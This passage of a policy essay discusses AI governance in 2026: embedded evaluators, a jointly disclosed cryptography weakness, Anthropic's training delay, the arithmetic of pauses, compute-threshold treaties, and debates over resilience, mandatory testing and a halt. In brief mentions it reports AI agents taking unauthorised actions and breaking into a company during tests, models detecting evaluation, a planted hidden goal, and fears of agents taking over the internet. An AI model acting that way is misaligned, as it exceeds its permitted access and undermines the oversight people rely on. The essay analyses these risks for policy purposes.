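These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them. But the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so, like the American framework, it largely does not cover models that a company keeps for itself.

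### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to get a finished model and a few weeks to test it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed placing them inside AI companies with roughly the access that employees have. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the results, and check that it keeps its safety promises. An agreement to slow down could not work unless somebody checked that companies were following it.

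In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

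Access matters. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted goal, the only team that failed to find it was the one that could only talk to the model. Anthropic compares its evaluators to examiners inside large banks, but the examiners' agencies can order a bank to change what it does, while the evaluator METR can only report what it finds and depends on the company for continued access.

### Keeping a discovery quiet

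When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government before the public. In their joint statement of 5 December, they didn't name the algorithms or explain the methods, but they told people to move to the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. As far as the companies know, the weaknesses don't affect those standards, and both companies now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

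This is the most encouraging recent case of rivals and governments acting together on an AI danger, but it was easier than most. The companies had little to gain from publishing the methods, and a substitute already existed, as one did for CFCs. The methods may also not stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably can too. Amodei thinks Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so banks and governments have about that long to replace their cryptography.

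### What a delay buys

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, will begin in January at the earliest instead of November. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

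This was Anthropic's second interruption in a few months. Over the summer, the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) adds that the forecasters' model probably understates the effect slightly.

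Even a complete stop by one company wouldn't achieve much. Suppose the leading company stops for a time *d* and its nearest rival is a time *L* behind. The most advanced AI in the world then arrives later by at most

min(*d*, *L*).

Once a rival has caught up with a company that paused, a longer pause only changes which company leads. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause therefore loses Anthropic significant ground to its rivals but barely changes the date when somebody builds a superintelligence.

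The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes one important model safer or harder to steal. But six weeks is short for this, since Anthropic took six months to get from Claude 4 to a model with much better safety training.

Amodei's other proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for research on its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effects if companies waited after every improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

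| Waiting period | AI able to do all AI research | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays accumulate because each generation of models has to wait, but the total is small because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the two sets of estimates don't independently confirm each other. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of three for a 60-day wait to gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

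The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and argues that slowing down is no help if the driver doesn't know where the edge is. Amodei would reply that driving more slowly gives developers time to look for it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about deception or loss of control, but that today's models are strong enough to do so.

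Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it hasn't become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban that takes effect before superintelligence exists has to cover weaker systems, and as the headline suggests, some of those may already be in use. The formula for a single company also applies to a single country. If the United States stopped and China didn't, the world would gain 6 to 12 months on Amodei's figures.

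### What a verified agreement would need

Many people inside the companies see the same problem. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. A summary published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes a similar proposal, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time, provided others could verify it.

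MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty that shows what verification might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the European threshold. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023.

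The two limits fit together because sixteen H100s would take about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so inspectors could safely ignore groups that small. This assumes that each chip achieves perhaps 40% of its maximum of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A thousand chips would need only a month. They would fit in an ordinary building and use about as much electricity as a thousand homes, so inspectors could easily miss them unless they had tracked the chips from the factory. The enormous data centres that companies now use for their best models would be much harder to hide.

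A fixed limit on training compute would become less effective as training methods improve. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, in four years a training run within the limit could achieve what takes 64 times as much computing today. The limit would have to keep falling, or the treaty would have to restrict research. MIRI's draft does restrict research, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can monitor research.

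The more dangerous governments think superintelligence is, the less thorough inspection has to be. Suppose a government values an agreed pause at 60, being first to a safe superintelligence at 100 and a catastrophe at 0 (all invented figures). If it puts the chance of catastrophe at *p*, cheating without inspection is worth 100(1 − *p*). At *p* = 5%, that is 95, which is more than 60, so the government will cheat. At *p* = 50%, it is 50, so the government will keep the agreement even if nobody checks, provided it trusts the other side to do the same.

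Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and being caught is worth 30. At *p* = 5%, cheating is worth

30*d* + 95(1 − *d*),

which falls below 60 once *d* exceeds 54%. Inspection therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and the more a government fears superintelligence, the less inspection it needs. Evidence about the danger would help an agreement in the same way that better monitoring would.

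Rendall and colleagues think there is still room for an agreement, because China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that a race could start a war or produce a superintelligence that neither side controls. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump has turned down calls for the two countries to work together on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

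### Resilience, mandatory testing or a halt

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance through better computer security and incident reporting. In their guide, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so governments needn't worry so much about how fast its capabilities grow. In their original essay, they warn that keeping AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

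Their best argument is that defences work whoever the attacker is. A bank that has replaced its cryptography is safe from a weakness in the old version, whether an American company, a Chinese one or a rogue model finds it. Restrictions work only until somebody gets around them. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it up. The events of June also support the warning about power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can demand almost anything in return.

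The main difficulty is that AI can do harm before anyone deploys it. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company this summer did so during a test. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the tests needed better security, which would certainly have helped, and that an AI can be controlled without being aligned. But their guide says that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard", which is difficult to believe after several leading companies failed at it in one summer. Resilience also assumes that society would survive the harm and be able to recover.

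Supporters of mandatory testing want the law to regulate what companies do before they release a model. Amodei proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The government could block a model's release or even its training. LawAI, which works on law and AI policy, wants to require companies to report serious incidents because voluntary reporting has proved insufficient.

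This approach is attractive because it applies the same rule to every company. A company that delays alone out of caution loses customers to its rivals, but it loses far fewer if they have to pass the same tests. One country can also adopt the rule without waiting for a treaty.

The weakness of giving government the power to block AI models is that nobody knows how to test for what matters most. An aviation regulator can ask for a failure rate, while an AI regulator would have to judge a model that may detect that it is being tested. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, which would let officials favour friends and punish critics. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that this had already happened in June, since the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months. The Center for American Progress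 therefore wants Congress to require public reasons for each decision and access to the courts. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes another concern, that American restrictions will let Chinese competitors win.

MIRI wants an international halt. Bensinger and colleagues think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, and that testing such systems is no use if all of them should fail. Lifland is less certain of disaster but reaches a similar conclusion, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so it can't slow down for that long on its own.

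Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. It would postpone cures for diseases, and if it failed, an authoritarian state might build superintelligence first. A halt would also need a standard for when to end it. The Montreal Protocol's members knew which chemicals to remove, but nobody can yet say what evidence would show that a superintelligence was safe to build. Without such a standard, a temporary halt could become permanent by default or collapse as soon as one government lost patience.

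Lifland's plan for that case is to pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead, while trying to slow China down. That fallback is fairly close to what Amodei already proposes, except that Lifland would try for an agreement first.
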